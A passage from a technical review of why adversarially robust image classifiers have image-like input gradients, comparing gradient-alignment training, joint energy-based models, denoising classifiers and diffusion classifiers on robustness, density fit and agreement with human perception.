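Their evidence for this is experimental. They trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10 to estimate 128 directions along the surface at each photograph. They then perturbed photographs by a fixed distance, either within these directions or perpendicular to them, and measured how much the classifier's output changed. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to perturbations off the surface than to those along it. As training put more weight on robustness, sensitivity off the surface fell steadily, while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Sensitivity along the surface fell only when the weight was high, and accuracy fell with it.

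Just past the point where the two sensitivities cross, about 95% of the gradient's squared length can still lie off the estimated surface, so the crossing does not show that the gradient lies mostly along it. The surface has 128 dimensions and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so a gradient in a random direction would have on average 128/3,072, or 4.2%, of its squared length along the surface. At that share, small on-surface and off-surface perturbations of equal length change the output by the same average squared amount. For half of the squared length to lie along the surface, the root-mean-square response to on-surface perturbations must be about 4.8 times the response to off-surface ones.

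The estimated surface may also be inaccurate. Autoencoders with few internal dimensions tend to produce blurry images, so the 128 directions could consist mainly of smooth, large-scale changes. In that case "off-manifold" would mean little more than "finely detailed", and the experiment would have shown that robust networks ignore fine detail. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations* (Bordt et al., 2023) avoids this uncertainty by training a classifier on images from a generator whose surface is known exactly, but those images are not real photographs.

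A network's gradient can also move closer to the surface of an image generator's outputs without retraining. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) averages a classifier's loss gradients over noisy copies of an image and finds that the average lies closer to this surface. Averaging does not change the classifier's parameters, and hence does not change its implicit density. Smoothing alone can therefore account for some of the alignment, and is a serious alternative to density fitting as an explanation for networks that robust training has made smooth.

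### A distractor in every picture

Srinivas and colleagues expect image-like gradients to follow only the signal, the part of the picture that carries information about the label. To test this, they built pictures like those in BlockMNIST, with the letter A in place of the uninformative block. The same letter appears in every picture, so its shape doesn't help tell digits apart. They added noise to the digit alone or to the letter alone and compared the changes in the network's output.

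The ordinary network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. An adversarially trained network showed a much larger difference, and its gradients looked image-like.

A density model of these pictures would have to include the letter. A damaged A never occurs in the data, so the score of any class should point toward repairing it. We would expect a network that has learned only what separates the digits to be insensitive to the letter, so this result favours Srinivas and colleagues' account. However, they define a classifier's output as its class probabilities, which don't change when all the logits shift together. A network's implicit density could therefore drop sharply when the A is damaged while its probabilities stay the same. The test thus reveals little about the implicit density, although the logit gradient over the letter could have shown whether such a drop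 existed.

They also concede that the division into signal and distractor does not hold in some datasets. When a dataset has many varied classes, the background often correlates with the label. The whole image then counts as signal, and their hypothesis no longer predicts that the gradient will single out the object. ImageNet, with its thousand classes, may well be such a dataset, yet robust classifiers trained on it have some of the best-known image-like gradients.

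### Training the gradients to look like images

Ganz and colleagues reversed the experiment. They trained the gradients to look like images and measured whether the network became robust. For each training image x and each possible class y, they chose a target direction g(x, y) and added a term to the loss that compares it with the logit gradient:

L(x, y_true) + λ Σ_y [1 − cos(∇f_y(x), g(x, y))]

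where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The networks trained only on clean images, and the added term doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so this is neither adversarial training nor a gradient penalty.

Their most elaborate targets came from a diffusion model trained with and without labels. They subtracted the score without a label from the score for class y, which gives the posterior gradient for noisy images. They used a middle noise level, because too little noise made the two scores almost identical and too much made their difference irrelevant to the particular image. They also tried much cruder targets that point from x toward a representative r_y of the class, g(x, y) = r_y − x. The representative was an arbitrary training image, the average of all images in the class, or the image in the class nearest to x.

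They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for an L2 radius of 0.5, including results for a vision transformer, which processes an image as patches.

| Training or target | ResNet-18, clean images | ResNet-18, under attack | Transformer, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.87% |
| One image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 15.47% |
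| Class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 13.73% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 13.91% |
| Diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 61.02% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 42.99% |

All the targets made the networks more robust, and the altered images that Ganz and colleagues generated from them showed features of the intended class. Raising λ made the gradients more image-like and the networks more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion targets gave 65.96% accuracy under attack, compared with 46.04% for adversarial training.

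The targets contain no information about the density of images as a whole, so the result doesn't show that the diffusion model passed its knowledge of image density to the classifier. Posterior gradients always average to zero across classes when weighted by the label probabilities. If the classifier's logit gradients matched the targets exactly, in length as well as direction, and its label probabilities were also right, the score of its implicit p(x) would be zero everywhere, which means its implicit density would be flat. The loss compares only directions, so training may not reach this solution, but a network could meet the objective perfectly without modelling which images are common.

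The crude targets make the same point in another way. A logit whose gradient is exactly r_y − x must be

f_y(x) = −½‖x − r_y‖² + constant

Read as a log density, the single-image target is a round Gaussian centred on one picture, with a standard deviation of 1 for every pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, almost every sample from it would look like static. It is a very poor model of dogs or trucks, yet on ResNet-18 it gave 84% of the robustness of the diffusion target. The trained networks can't have matched it exactly, since choosing the nearest of ten pictures would give far less than 79.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Still, training pushed their gradients toward those of a poor density model, and the networks became robust.

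On the transformer, however, the diffusion targets were about four times as effective as the crude ones. This may be only because better targets allow a heavier weight. Ganz and colleagues chose the weight λ separately for each method, and for the transformer it was 3 with the diffusion targets and 0.1 with the others. A heavy weight on a bad target would presumably ruin accuracy. So the quality of the target matters, at least on some architectures, but this doesn't show that density is the aspect that matters.

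All the targets came from images, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the robustness depended on the gradients looking like images. A target such as r_y − x changes smoothly with x, so a network gradient that matches it also changes direction smoothly. Assigning each class a smooth but meaningless pattern might have produced some of the same robustness. The published comparison lacks this control, which would separate the effect of image-likeness from that of smoothness.

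### Aligning gradients with edges

Adrián Rodríguez-Muñoz, Tongzhou Wang and Antonio Torralba ran a larger version of this kind of experiment in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They used full-size ImageNet photographs and Swin, a type of vision transformer. Attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255. They first tried a plain gradient penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives. It gave 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack with about 60% of the compute of adversarial training, which gave 56.12%. The two networks' gradients looked much alike.

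Like the smoothed classifiers of Kaur and colleagues, the penalised network had image-like gradients even though its training did not search for adversarial examples. Earlier researchers had found gradient penalties far less effective on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attributed much of the difference to the activation function. A ResNet-50 trained with the penalty reached 6.82% accuracy under attack with ReLU and 30.00% with GELU, a smooth alternative. Adversarial training gave about 32% with either.

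Their measurements also help with the earlier question of whether loss gradients look cleaner in robust networks simply because they have shrunk less. Confident classifiers have posterior gradients that shrink and may be swamped by noise from training, and robust networks are less confident. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) puts their typical confidence at 60% to 70% on CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for many ordinary networks. But on ImageNet, the absolute derivatives of the loss added up to 3,892 on average for an ordinary Swin network and 37 for an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network's noisy gradients are therefore usually not a faint signal magnified for display, although an average like this can hide many images with tiny gradients.

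Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then noticed that robust gradients concentrate on the edges in a photograph. They computed an edge map by adding the squares of the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness, and trained a new network to align its logit gradients with this map. The table gives correlations between the logarithm of the edge map and the logarithm of the size of the loss gradient at each pixel.

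| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.44 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.57 |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 56.12% | +0.57 |
| Edge alignment | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.39 |

Edge alignment alone gave 62% of the robustness of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The result also makes it harder to claim that robustness and image-like gradients must come from a fitted density. An edge map is never negative, so a gradient that matched it would point toward brightening at every edge, whereas the score would point toward brightening some pixels and darkening others, depending on what would make the picture more plausible.

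The edge map is also the same for every class, so a network could in principle satisfy the new objective by adding to all its logits a single function whose gradient follows the edges. This would leave every prediction unchanged and the network as fragile as before. Evidently this did not happen, because the network became much more robust and its loss gradient, in which a shared function cancels, also moved toward the edges. This supports the idea that the architecture links the part that all logits share to the differences between them. If so, the logit gradients of real networks are less arbitrary than shift invariance allows.

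*DeepDefense* (2025) uses an even simpler target and trains the loss gradient to point along the input image. Such a gradient looks like the image because it is a multiple of it. To first order, perturbations at right angles to the image then leave the loss unchanged, which is the basis for the method's claimed robustness. The condition can't hold everywhere, because the loss would then be the same for all images of equal Euclidean length, and the classifier could use little more than overall brightness.

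A network can produce gradient visualizations that look like images without being robust. Before settling on their final method, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to align the image's edges with a saliency map, which records the largest absolute derivative at each pixel and ignores its sign. The resulting maps looked like the photographs, but the network was not robust. Its gradient had the right size at each pixel, but the sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels, so finely patterned noise could still change the output.

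## Classifiers trained to model images: joint energy-based and diffusion-based

Some classifiers are trained to model the density of images, so they test the density explanation more directly than robust classifiers, which may have learned a density only as a side effect. If fitting the density well causes both image-like gradients and robustness, these classifiers should have both without training on adversarial examples.

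### Training a joint energy-based classifier

JEM uses an ordinary classifier network and its implicit density. The joint log density has two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

Cross-entropy training raises the first part. To raise the second, Grathwohl and colleagues lower the energy E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) at each training image x and raise it at a negative sample x̂, an image that the network itself generates:

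L(x, y) + E(x) − E(x̂)

Shifting all of an image's logits by the same amount changes the added terms but not the cross-entropy, so the added terms train the part of the logits that the cross-entropy does not constrain.

The negative samples come from Langevin dynamics. The researchers keep a store of 10,000 generated images. For each sample they take an image from the store, or pure noise 5% of the time, and apply 20 steps of

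x̂ ← x̂ − ∇E(x̂) + 0.01 ξ

before they put the result back. The term −∇E(x̂) is the score of the implicit p(x). JEM therefore trains on the places where its own input gradient leads. If following the gradient from noise ends in static, the static becomes a negative sample and its energy goes up. Image-like gradients are less surprising here than in a robust classifier, because the training acts on them almost directly.

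JEM's sampler is not correct, as Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge. Langevin dynamics with a step of 1 needs noise with a standard deviation of √2, and JEM's noise is about 140 times smaller. They chose weaker noise because noise of the correct size drowns out the gradient. In theory, noise this weak makes the chain converge to a density proportional to p(x) raised to the power 20,000, rather than to p(x). If training matched that sharpened density to the data, the peaks of p(x) would be in the right places, but the gradient of log p(x) would be 20,000 times too small. Chains of 20 steps don't converge, so this is only a guide, but it is a reason not to treat the size of JEM's gradient as the size of a true score.

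### Accuracy, samples and stability

On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of test images correctly. With ordinary training, the same network reached 93.6%, or 95.8% with batch normalisation, a standard component the researchers had removed. JEM's Fréchet distance (lower is better) was 38.4, compared with 25.5 for SNGAN, a dedicated image generator of the time. Its Inception Score of 8.76 was higher than SNGAN's 8.59, but the researchers had kept only the 10% of samples that the network classified most confidently. Unfiltered samples from a single network scored 7.82.

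The samples also show oddities in the density. The hundred generated images with the highest p(x) were all cars, although cars make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. Within a class, objects on white backgrounds had the highest densities and colourful scenes had the lowest. That may be right, since a plain background can have a high density per unit volume even if plain photographs are rare. The effect of a chain's age is harder to justify. Chains that had run for a short time almost always showed frogs, and those that had run for a long time almost always showed cars. If the chains had been sampling from a fixed distribution, the class would not have depended on their age.

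The best evidence about how the gradients look comes from a test by Grathwohl and colleagues, who started from noise and changed the image until a classifier was more than 90% sure that it showed a car. The result was unstructured noise for an ordinary classifier, an image with some structure that did not look realistic for an adversarially trained one, and recognisable parts of cars for JEM. The test maximises p(y|x), which stays the same if the same function of the image is added to every logit, so training on the density must also have changed the differences between the class logits. This evidence comes from one figure showing one class, judged by eye.

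Grathwohl and colleagues' networks regularly diverged during training, and the researchers had to restart them with a lower learning rate or more sampling steps. They traced the failures to occasional stored images with unusually high energy, which produce very large parameter updates. In *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, Knopov (2026) repeated the experiment and applied one of these remedies from the start, using 40 sampling steps. The accuracy was almost the same, at 92.88%, and the Fréchet distance was a little worse, at 44.46. All four runs, two of them with a modified sampler, diverged between epochs 115 and 132, short of the original 150.

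Knopov's measurements also suggest that JEM's implicit density is nearly flat, which raises doubt about how well JEM fits the density it is trained to model. At the best checkpoint of one run, the average energy was −0.259 for CIFAR-10 photographs and −0.205 for photographs of house numbers, which the network had never seen. That difference corresponds to a density only about 5% higher for the CIFAR-10 photographs, whereas log densities of images with 3,072 pixel values usually differ by far more. At five of the seven checkpoints in that run, the house numbers had the higher average density. Generators that compute exact densities often rank them higher too, so the ranking alone doesn't indicate a bad fit. But the small differences agree with the score-matching values of Zhu and colleagues, by which JEM fitted the data worse than a flat density would.

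### How robust JEM is

Grathwohl and colleagues attacked JEM with PGD and found it considerably more robust than an ordinary classifier, but less robust than adversarially trained ones at many perturbation sizes. Running the sampler on the input for a few steps before classifying it made JEM more robust, and ten steps helped more than one. The attacker could compute gradients through these steps, so the improvement did not come simply from hiding the gradient.

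Later tests with AutoAttack found less robustness. When attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, Chen, Dong and colleagues measured 8.20% accuracy in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023). Jiang and colleagues reported 4.28% for attacks with the same kind of limit. For an L2 radius of 0.5, Chen and colleagues found 26.37%, while Yin and colleagues (2026) list 40.5%, compared with 75.73% for an adversarially trained network. Modelling images seems to bring some robustness, but much less than adversarial training does.

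Improved versions of JEM don't clarify the relation between density fit and robustness. *JEM++* (2021) starts its chains from more informative images than uniform noise, which makes training faster and more stable. *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (Yang, Su and Ji, 2022) smooths the energy during training and stops using altered photographs, such as padded crops, in the density term. The resulting model, SADA-JEM, reaches 95.5% accuracy and a Fréchet distance of 9.41, a large improvement on JEM's 38.4. Yang, Su and Ji report that it is also more robust than JEM, and Jiang and colleagues' PGD results support this, but it is less robust in the L2 results that Yin and colleagues list, at 31.93% compared with 40.5% for JEM. If density fit were the main cause of robustness, such a large gain in sample quality should have produced a clear gain in robustness.

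### Replacing the sampler with adversarial training

Other methods keep JEM's energy but find negative samples differently. One variant trains a separate generator to supply them. Korst and Asadulaev kept Langevin sampling and combined it with adversarial examples, which they found made training more stable.

Yin and colleagues went further and removed Langevin sampling. They start from a network that has already had adversarial training and continue that training with an additional energy loss. PGD changes unrelated images until their energy is low, and the loss teaches the network to tell the results from real photographs. With D(x) = 1/(1 + exp(E(x))), the loss is

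−log D(x) − log(1 − D(x̂))

Its updates shrink when the energy becomes extreme, unlike JEM's, and none of the runs diverged. In theory, the model learns from the loss only which images can occur, so this is density training in a weak sense.

The experiment compares networks before and after adding the energy loss, with adversarial training in both cases. The attacks use an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet.

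| Network | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Adversarial | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| | With energy loss | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| | With energy loss | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet | Adversarial | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |
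| | With energy loss | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 |

The generated images improved by a factor of two to six, and robustness changed by no more than 0.02 points. Using more PGD steps to find negative samples on CIFAR-10 improved the Fréchet distance again, to 7.57, but lowered accuracy under attack to 74.65%. The robustness of a larger network, ConvNeXt-Large, did rise, from 33.38% to 56.40%. But that network had earlier been trained against attacks that limited the change to each pixel, so the gain may come from a change of attack rather than from the energy loss.

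The energy loss also improved the images made by using the network's gradients to alter existing photographs. Yin and colleagues altered photographs until a network assigned them to another class, then compared the results with real images of that class. At a confidence of about 0.89, the average Fréchet distance was 25.53 for their network and 43.18 for RATIO, an adversarially trained classifier also trained to give low-confidence predictions on unrelated images. Since the two networks are about equally robust, training a network to model images can make its gradients more image-like without making it more robust. This supports the density explanation of the gradients but not of the robustness.

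Results from Jiang and colleagues' method support the same conclusion. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.96% with the adversarial classification loss alone and 64.69% with the energy-gap term added. Adding the density term as well gave 64.61%, so that term had almost no effect on robustness. The best version of the method, built on SADA-JEM, reached 90.39% accuracy on clean images, 66.30% under attack and a Fréchet distance of 27.42.

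As of late 2026, adversarial training is still the standard way to make classifiers robust. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, all rely on it. Researchers still use JEM, for example to compare networks with people in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that JEMs have been tested almost only on images. Other joint models don't use energies. In *Joint Flow Matching*, McAlister and Szymanski (2026) trained one network that turns noise into an image when run forwards and recovers an image's label when run backwards. They found good accuracy and well-calibrated confidence, but this kind of classifier has no logits to read as log densities.

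### A classifier whose gradient removes noise

Thiry and Guth avoid both sampling and the search for negative images by using denoising score matching. Their network computes features h(x̃) of a noisy image x̃ = x + σε. A linear layer turns the features into logits, and the softmax gives p(y|x̃) as usual. The density has its own simple formula, with a learned vector w:

log p(x̃) = −½ (w·h(x̃))² − log Z

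Adding log p(x̃) to log p(y|x̃) gives the joint log density. A separate output learns log p(x̃), which is added equally to every logit and so does not change the softmax.

The training loss is

−log p(y|x̃) + ‖σ∇log p(x̃) + ε‖²

The second term is the denoising score-matching objective, rescaled for each noise level. Computing it takes a forward pass through the network to get log p(x̃) and a backward pass to get its gradient with respect to the pixels. The network therefore works as a classifier when run forwards and as a denoiser when the backward pass is added. Most score-based generators use a network that outputs the score directly, but this one produces the score as an input gradient, as the density explanation supposes a robust classifier does.

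The gradient of an ordinary ResNet removes noise badly, so Thiry and Guth changed the architecture. They used smooth activations, removed constant offsets from the layers, reduced normalisation and added side connections that make the backward pass resemble a standard denoiser. If a classifier needs both a denoising loss and a redesigned architecture before its gradient removes noise well, the gradient of a standard robust network is unlikely to be an accurate score, which is a reason for caution about the density explanation.

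| Data | Training | Accuracy | Denoising quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Classification only | 96.1% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoising only | – | 29.28 dB |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 96.3% | 29.00 dB |
| ImageNet | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 69.8% | – |
| ImageNet | Both | 68.6% | 31.94 dB |

The last column gives the signal-to-noise ratio after removing noise of 25 brightness levels (higher is better). The joint network is nearly as good as DRUNet, a dedicated denoiser, which scored 29.20 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network took 1.3 hours to train, compared with 36 hours for JEM on different hardware. The method also works on full-size ImageNet photographs.

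Under PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, with either an L2 limit or a limit on each pixel, the network was more robust than an ordinary ResNet-18 but less robust than JEM. Thiry and Guth plot these results but give none for ImageNet. The modest gain may not come from the density term, because the classification loss also used images with noise of up to 20 brightness levels. Training a classifier on noisy images without a density term can make it somewhat more robust, and Zhu and colleagues found that it makes gradients more image-like.

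The density explanation does not easily account for the comparison with JEM, because the network with a stable, nearly state-of-the-art denoising gradient is less robust than JEM, which has a doubtful density and a faulty sampler. This may be because the two methods train on different regions of image space. Denoising trains the gradient at photographs with random noise added, and random noise almost never resembles an adversarial perturbation. JEM is closer to adversarial training in this respect, because its sampler follows the network's own gradient and can find unusual images to which the network wrongly assigns a high density.

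Thiry and Guth's model denoises well, but in preliminary experiments its samples were worse than those of standard diffusion models. When they examined how it denoises a given photograph, the patterns it amplified most were large-scale features of the image, and those it removed looked like unstructured noise. This shows that the curvature of the learned log density follows visible structure, but it does not test how the posterior gradient looks.

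### How a diffusion classifier works

A diffusion model can act as a classifier without any further training, provided that it accepts a label as an input. Chen and colleagues' version works as follows for an image x:

1. Add Gaussian noise to get x̃ = x + σε.
2. For each class y, give the network x̃ and the label y, and let it estimate the noise. Call the estimate n(x̃, y).
3. Measure the squared error of each estimate, and average it over many noise levels.
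4. Choose the class with the smallest average error.

If the image shows a cat, the label "cat" should help the network remove the noise, and "truck" should mislead it. The average error for class y, with a weight w(σ) for each noise level, is

ℓ_y(x) = E[ w(σ) ‖n(x̃, y) − ε‖² ]

With suitable weights, −ℓ_y(x) plus a constant is a lower bound on log p(x|y). If the bound is close and the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

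p(y|x) = exp(−ℓ_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(−ℓ_k(x))

This is a softmax with −ℓ_y(x) as the logit. If the weighted errors for "cat" and "dog" are 100 and 102.2 and all others are much larger, the classifier assigns "cat" a probability of about 90%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between errors, which can be small compared with the errors.

The method is slow. With ten classes and a thousand noise levels, classifying one image takes ten thousand passes through the network. Chen and colleagues reduced the number of passes by training a network that estimates the noise for all classes in one pass.

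### The posterior gradient of a diffusion classifier

Since the logits are −ℓ_y(x), the general formula for the posterior gradient gives

∇log p(y|x) = Σ_k p(k|x) ∇ℓ_k(x) − ∇ℓ_y(x)

For a fixed draw of noise, changing x changes x̃ by the same amount. The chain rule then gives

∇ℓ_y(x) = 2 E[ w(σ) J_yᵀ (n(x̃, y) − ε) ]

where J_y is the matrix of derivatives of the noise estimate n(x̃, y) with respect to the pixels of x̃.

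The diffusion model's own score at noise level σ is just −n(x̃, y)/σ, which takes one forward pass to compute. The posterior gradient, by contrast, subtracts an average over the classes, combines many noise levels, and contains J_y, which requires a backward pass through the network. Training a diffusion model makes n accurate but doesn't directly constrain its derivatives. A function can be nearly right everywhere and still have large errors in its gradient, as with the rippled probabilities of Sahu and colleagues. A diffusion model that generates flawless images could therefore give a classifier with a noisy posterior gradient, although averaging over noise should reduce the problem.

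Even with a perfect model, the factor J_y changes the direction of the gradient. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with a coarse visible pattern and a faint detail, the difference between the class scores at σ = 0.5 is proportional to (0.80, 0.38), which lies 25.7° from the visible axis. The best noise estimator responds 4.8 times as strongly to the detail as to the pattern, because the detail normally varies so little that any change in it looks like noise. Multiplying by these responses gives a posterior gradient proportional to (0.64, 1.48), which lies 66.6° from the visible axis. At the same noise level, the classifier's gradient therefore follows the visible pattern much less closely than the model's score does.

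We can also add up the noise levels, with the weights that make the likelihood bound exact. For the Gaussian classes, the sum over all levels above a minimum σ₀ gives a gradient in the direction

(Σ + σ₀²I)⁻¹ μ

This is the gradient of the best classifier for images with noise of standard deviation σ₀. If σ₀ is zero, the diffusion classifier is the optimal classifier for clean images, and its gradient is (1, 10), which hardly shows the visible pattern. If the smallest noise level is 0.5, the gradient is back at 25.7°. So in this example, leaving out the lowest noise levels makes the classifier robust and its gradient image-like by making the density less accurate, and a perfect density model has neither effect.

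### Conflicting results on robustness

Chen and colleagues tested diffusion classifiers on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They attacked the images with AutoAttack, limiting changes either to 8 brightness levels per pixel or to an L2 distance of 0.5, and with an attack that slightly distorts an image's geometry. For comparison, they tested the score-based classifier that Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2021, which also applies Bayes' rule to a generative model but computes log p(x|y) by integrating along the path that turns the image into noise.

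| Classifier | Clean images | Pixel limit | L2 limit | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based, by integration | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Diffusion classifier with likelihood maximisation | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |
| Adversarial, pixel limit | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |

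The first two rows are the most important for the density explanation. Both classifiers rely on a trained density model and are accurate on clean images, yet one has no robustness and the other nearly matches adversarial training under the L2 attack. Training for density is evidently not enough for robustness, so how the classifier uses the density must matter as well.

The Gaussian example suggests one possible explanation. A likelihood computed by integration should include the finest details, whereas each logit of the diffusion classifier is an average over noisy copies of the image, much like randomized smoothing. In line with this, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) studies provable guarantees for diffusion classifiers. Chen and colleagues also found that using far fewer noise levels barely changed accuracy on clean images but significantly reduced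 robustness. They attribute this to a poorer estimate of the likelihood, but fewer levels also mean less averaging, which could explain it too. Nobody seems to have separated the two explanations, for instance by varying the lowest noise level while keeping the number of levels fixed.

Chen and colleagues argue that a better density model would be even more robust. They derive the diffusion model with the lowest possible error on a given set of images, and report that the resulting classifier has 100% accuracy under both kinds of attack. However, that set includes the test images with their correct labels. The model compares the input with these stored examples, and a slightly perturbed test image is still far closer to its original than to any other image. The classifier is hard to fool because it has memorised the answers, so the result doesn't show that an accurate density of natural images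 would make a classifier robust.

The third row of the table adds likelihood maximisation. Before classifying an image, the method changes it in five steps to lower the diffusion model's error, computed without a label, which should raise p(x). Each pixel can move by up to 8 levels. Accuracy under the pixel-limited attack rises from 35.94% to 75.67%. The same cleaning followed by a conventional classifier gives 71.68%, so most of this robustness comes from cleaning the image rather than from classifying it with a density. JEM's extra sampling steps work in a similar way. In both cases the density gradient helps repair an attacked image, but this does not show that robust classifiers contain such a gradient.

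These numbers depend on how good the attacks are. Computing the exact gradient through five cleaning steps takes too much memory, so Chen and colleagues approximated it. With a single step, where they could run both attacks, accuracy was 69.53% under the exact attack and 69.92% under the approximate one. This is reassuring, but it doesn't test the approximation for five steps. The plain diffusion classifier is easier to evaluate. Its gradient hardly varies between random draws, with an average cosine similarity of 98.48%, so randomness is probably not protecting it. Its accuracy is the same under the distortion attack as on clean images, which could mean either that it is perfectly robust or that the attack wasn't working properly.

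Earlier results for DiffPure, a related defence, are a reason for caution. DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The original paper reported 71.29% accuracy under the pixel-limited attack, but Chen and colleagues reduced this to 44.53% with a stronger attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another re-evaluation that found 45.83%, and explains that random noise and the computation needed for exact gradients make such defences particularly hard to test.

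There are few newer evaluations of diffusion classifiers themselves. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) built one from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and found it highly robust on CIFAR-10 even without training for the purpose. Further training with the correct labels made it more robust. By contrast, Yin and colleagues list weak robustness for EGC, a 2023 classifier that learns the score of images within a diffusion framework. EGC classifies 78.90% of ImageNet photographs correctly and has a Fréchet distance of 6.05, but its accuracy falls to 13.56% under an L2 attack of radius 3.0, about a third of what a much smaller adversarially trained ResNet-50 achieves. EGC gets its label probabilities from a trained classifier rather than by comparing denoising errors, so this result also suggests that the robustness of diffusion classifiers comes at least partly from that comparison.

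### Density, robustness and gradients compared

The table compares these classifiers with ordinary and adversarially trained ones. Robustness is accuracy under L2 attacks of radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 unless noted otherwise. The last column describes the gradient of the classifier's own output, not the diffusion model's score, because every diffusion model has a score that can generate images. "No evidence" means that none of the work discussed here tested the property. The most useful missing result is the posterior gradient of the plain diffusion classifier, which is trained to model density and is robust without adversarial training. If that gradient looked like noise, it would show that a classifier built entirely on a density model can be robust without having image-like gradients.

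| Classifier | Trained for density | Robustness | Image-like gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | About 0% | No |
| Adversarially trained | No | 75.73% | Yes |
| JEM | Yes | 26.37% or 40.5%, depending on the source | Yes, in one test with cars |
| SADA-JEM | Yes | 31.93% | Good samples from the energy gradient; no evidence for the posterior gradient |
| Adversarial with energy loss | Only for which images can occur | 75.75% | Yes |
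| Thiry and Guth's network | Yes | Between ordinary and JEM, under PGD | No evidence beyond a magnified example |
| EGC | Yes | 13.56% on ImageNet, radius 3.0 | No evidence |
| Score-based, by integration | Yes | 0.00% | No evidence |
| Diffusion classifier | Yes | 76.95% | No evidence |

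## Human-likeness when the training objective is varied

A classifier can resemble people in ways unrelated to how its gradients look. It might misclassify the same images, have low confidence on the same ambiguous ones, or rely on the same parts of an object. If modelling the density of images makes a network more human-like in general, it should also increase these similarities.

Most comparisons can't isolate the effect of the training objective on human-likeness, because a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier also differ in architecture, size and training data. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Jorge Chang Ortega and three colleagues kept the architecture and data fixed and varied only the objective.

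### Eleven settings between two objectives

They trained joint energy-based classifiers to maximise a weighted sum of the two parts of the joint log density:

(1 − α) log p(y|x) + α c log p(x)

The factor c rescales the second part so that both parts have similar-sized effects on the network's parameters. At α = 0 the network learns only to predict labels, and at α = 1 it learns only to model images. The team trained networks at 11 values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and computer-rendered surfaces, and compared them with people on six benchmarks.

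| Benchmark | Measure of agreement with people | Human reference | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual similarity | How often the network picks the same one of two distorted patches as closer to the original | 83% | 0.6 |
| Gloss | Correlation with ratings of how glossy 50 rendered surfaces look | 1, in theory | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | Cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and the labels that about 51 people gave each CIFAR-10 image (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.8 |
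| Errors on distorted images | Error consistency, or whether network and person fail on the same images | 0.39 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape or texture | Shape bias, or how often the network goes by shape when shape and texture conflict | 96% | 0.5–0.6 |
| Diagnostic regions | Rank correlation between the network's importance maps and regions that people marked as useful for recognition | 1, after scaling by agreement between people | 0.3 |

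Error consistency corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If two observers are each right on 80% of images and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images. If they instead match on 84%, their error consistency is 0.5, because 84% is halfway between 68% and 100%.

Chang Ortega and colleagues stress that neither extreme was best on any benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the best of the 11 settings were random on each of six independent benchmarks, there would still be about a 30% chance that neither extreme was best on any of them. In addition, the purely generative network can't be expected to name objects, because its classification layer never learns the labels.

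The gloss benchmark avoids that handicap, because the researchers derived each network's gloss ratings from a simple classifier fitted to its internal features. Among networks with the same architecture, the purely discriminative one still agreed with people better than the purely generative one did, and the network at α = 0.5, which combined the two objectives, did better than both. The α = 0.5 network also did better than PixelVAE, an image generator that Storrs, Anderson and Fleming had used in 2021. They had found that PixelVAE predicted gloss ratings better than a supervised network, and took this as support for generative learning.

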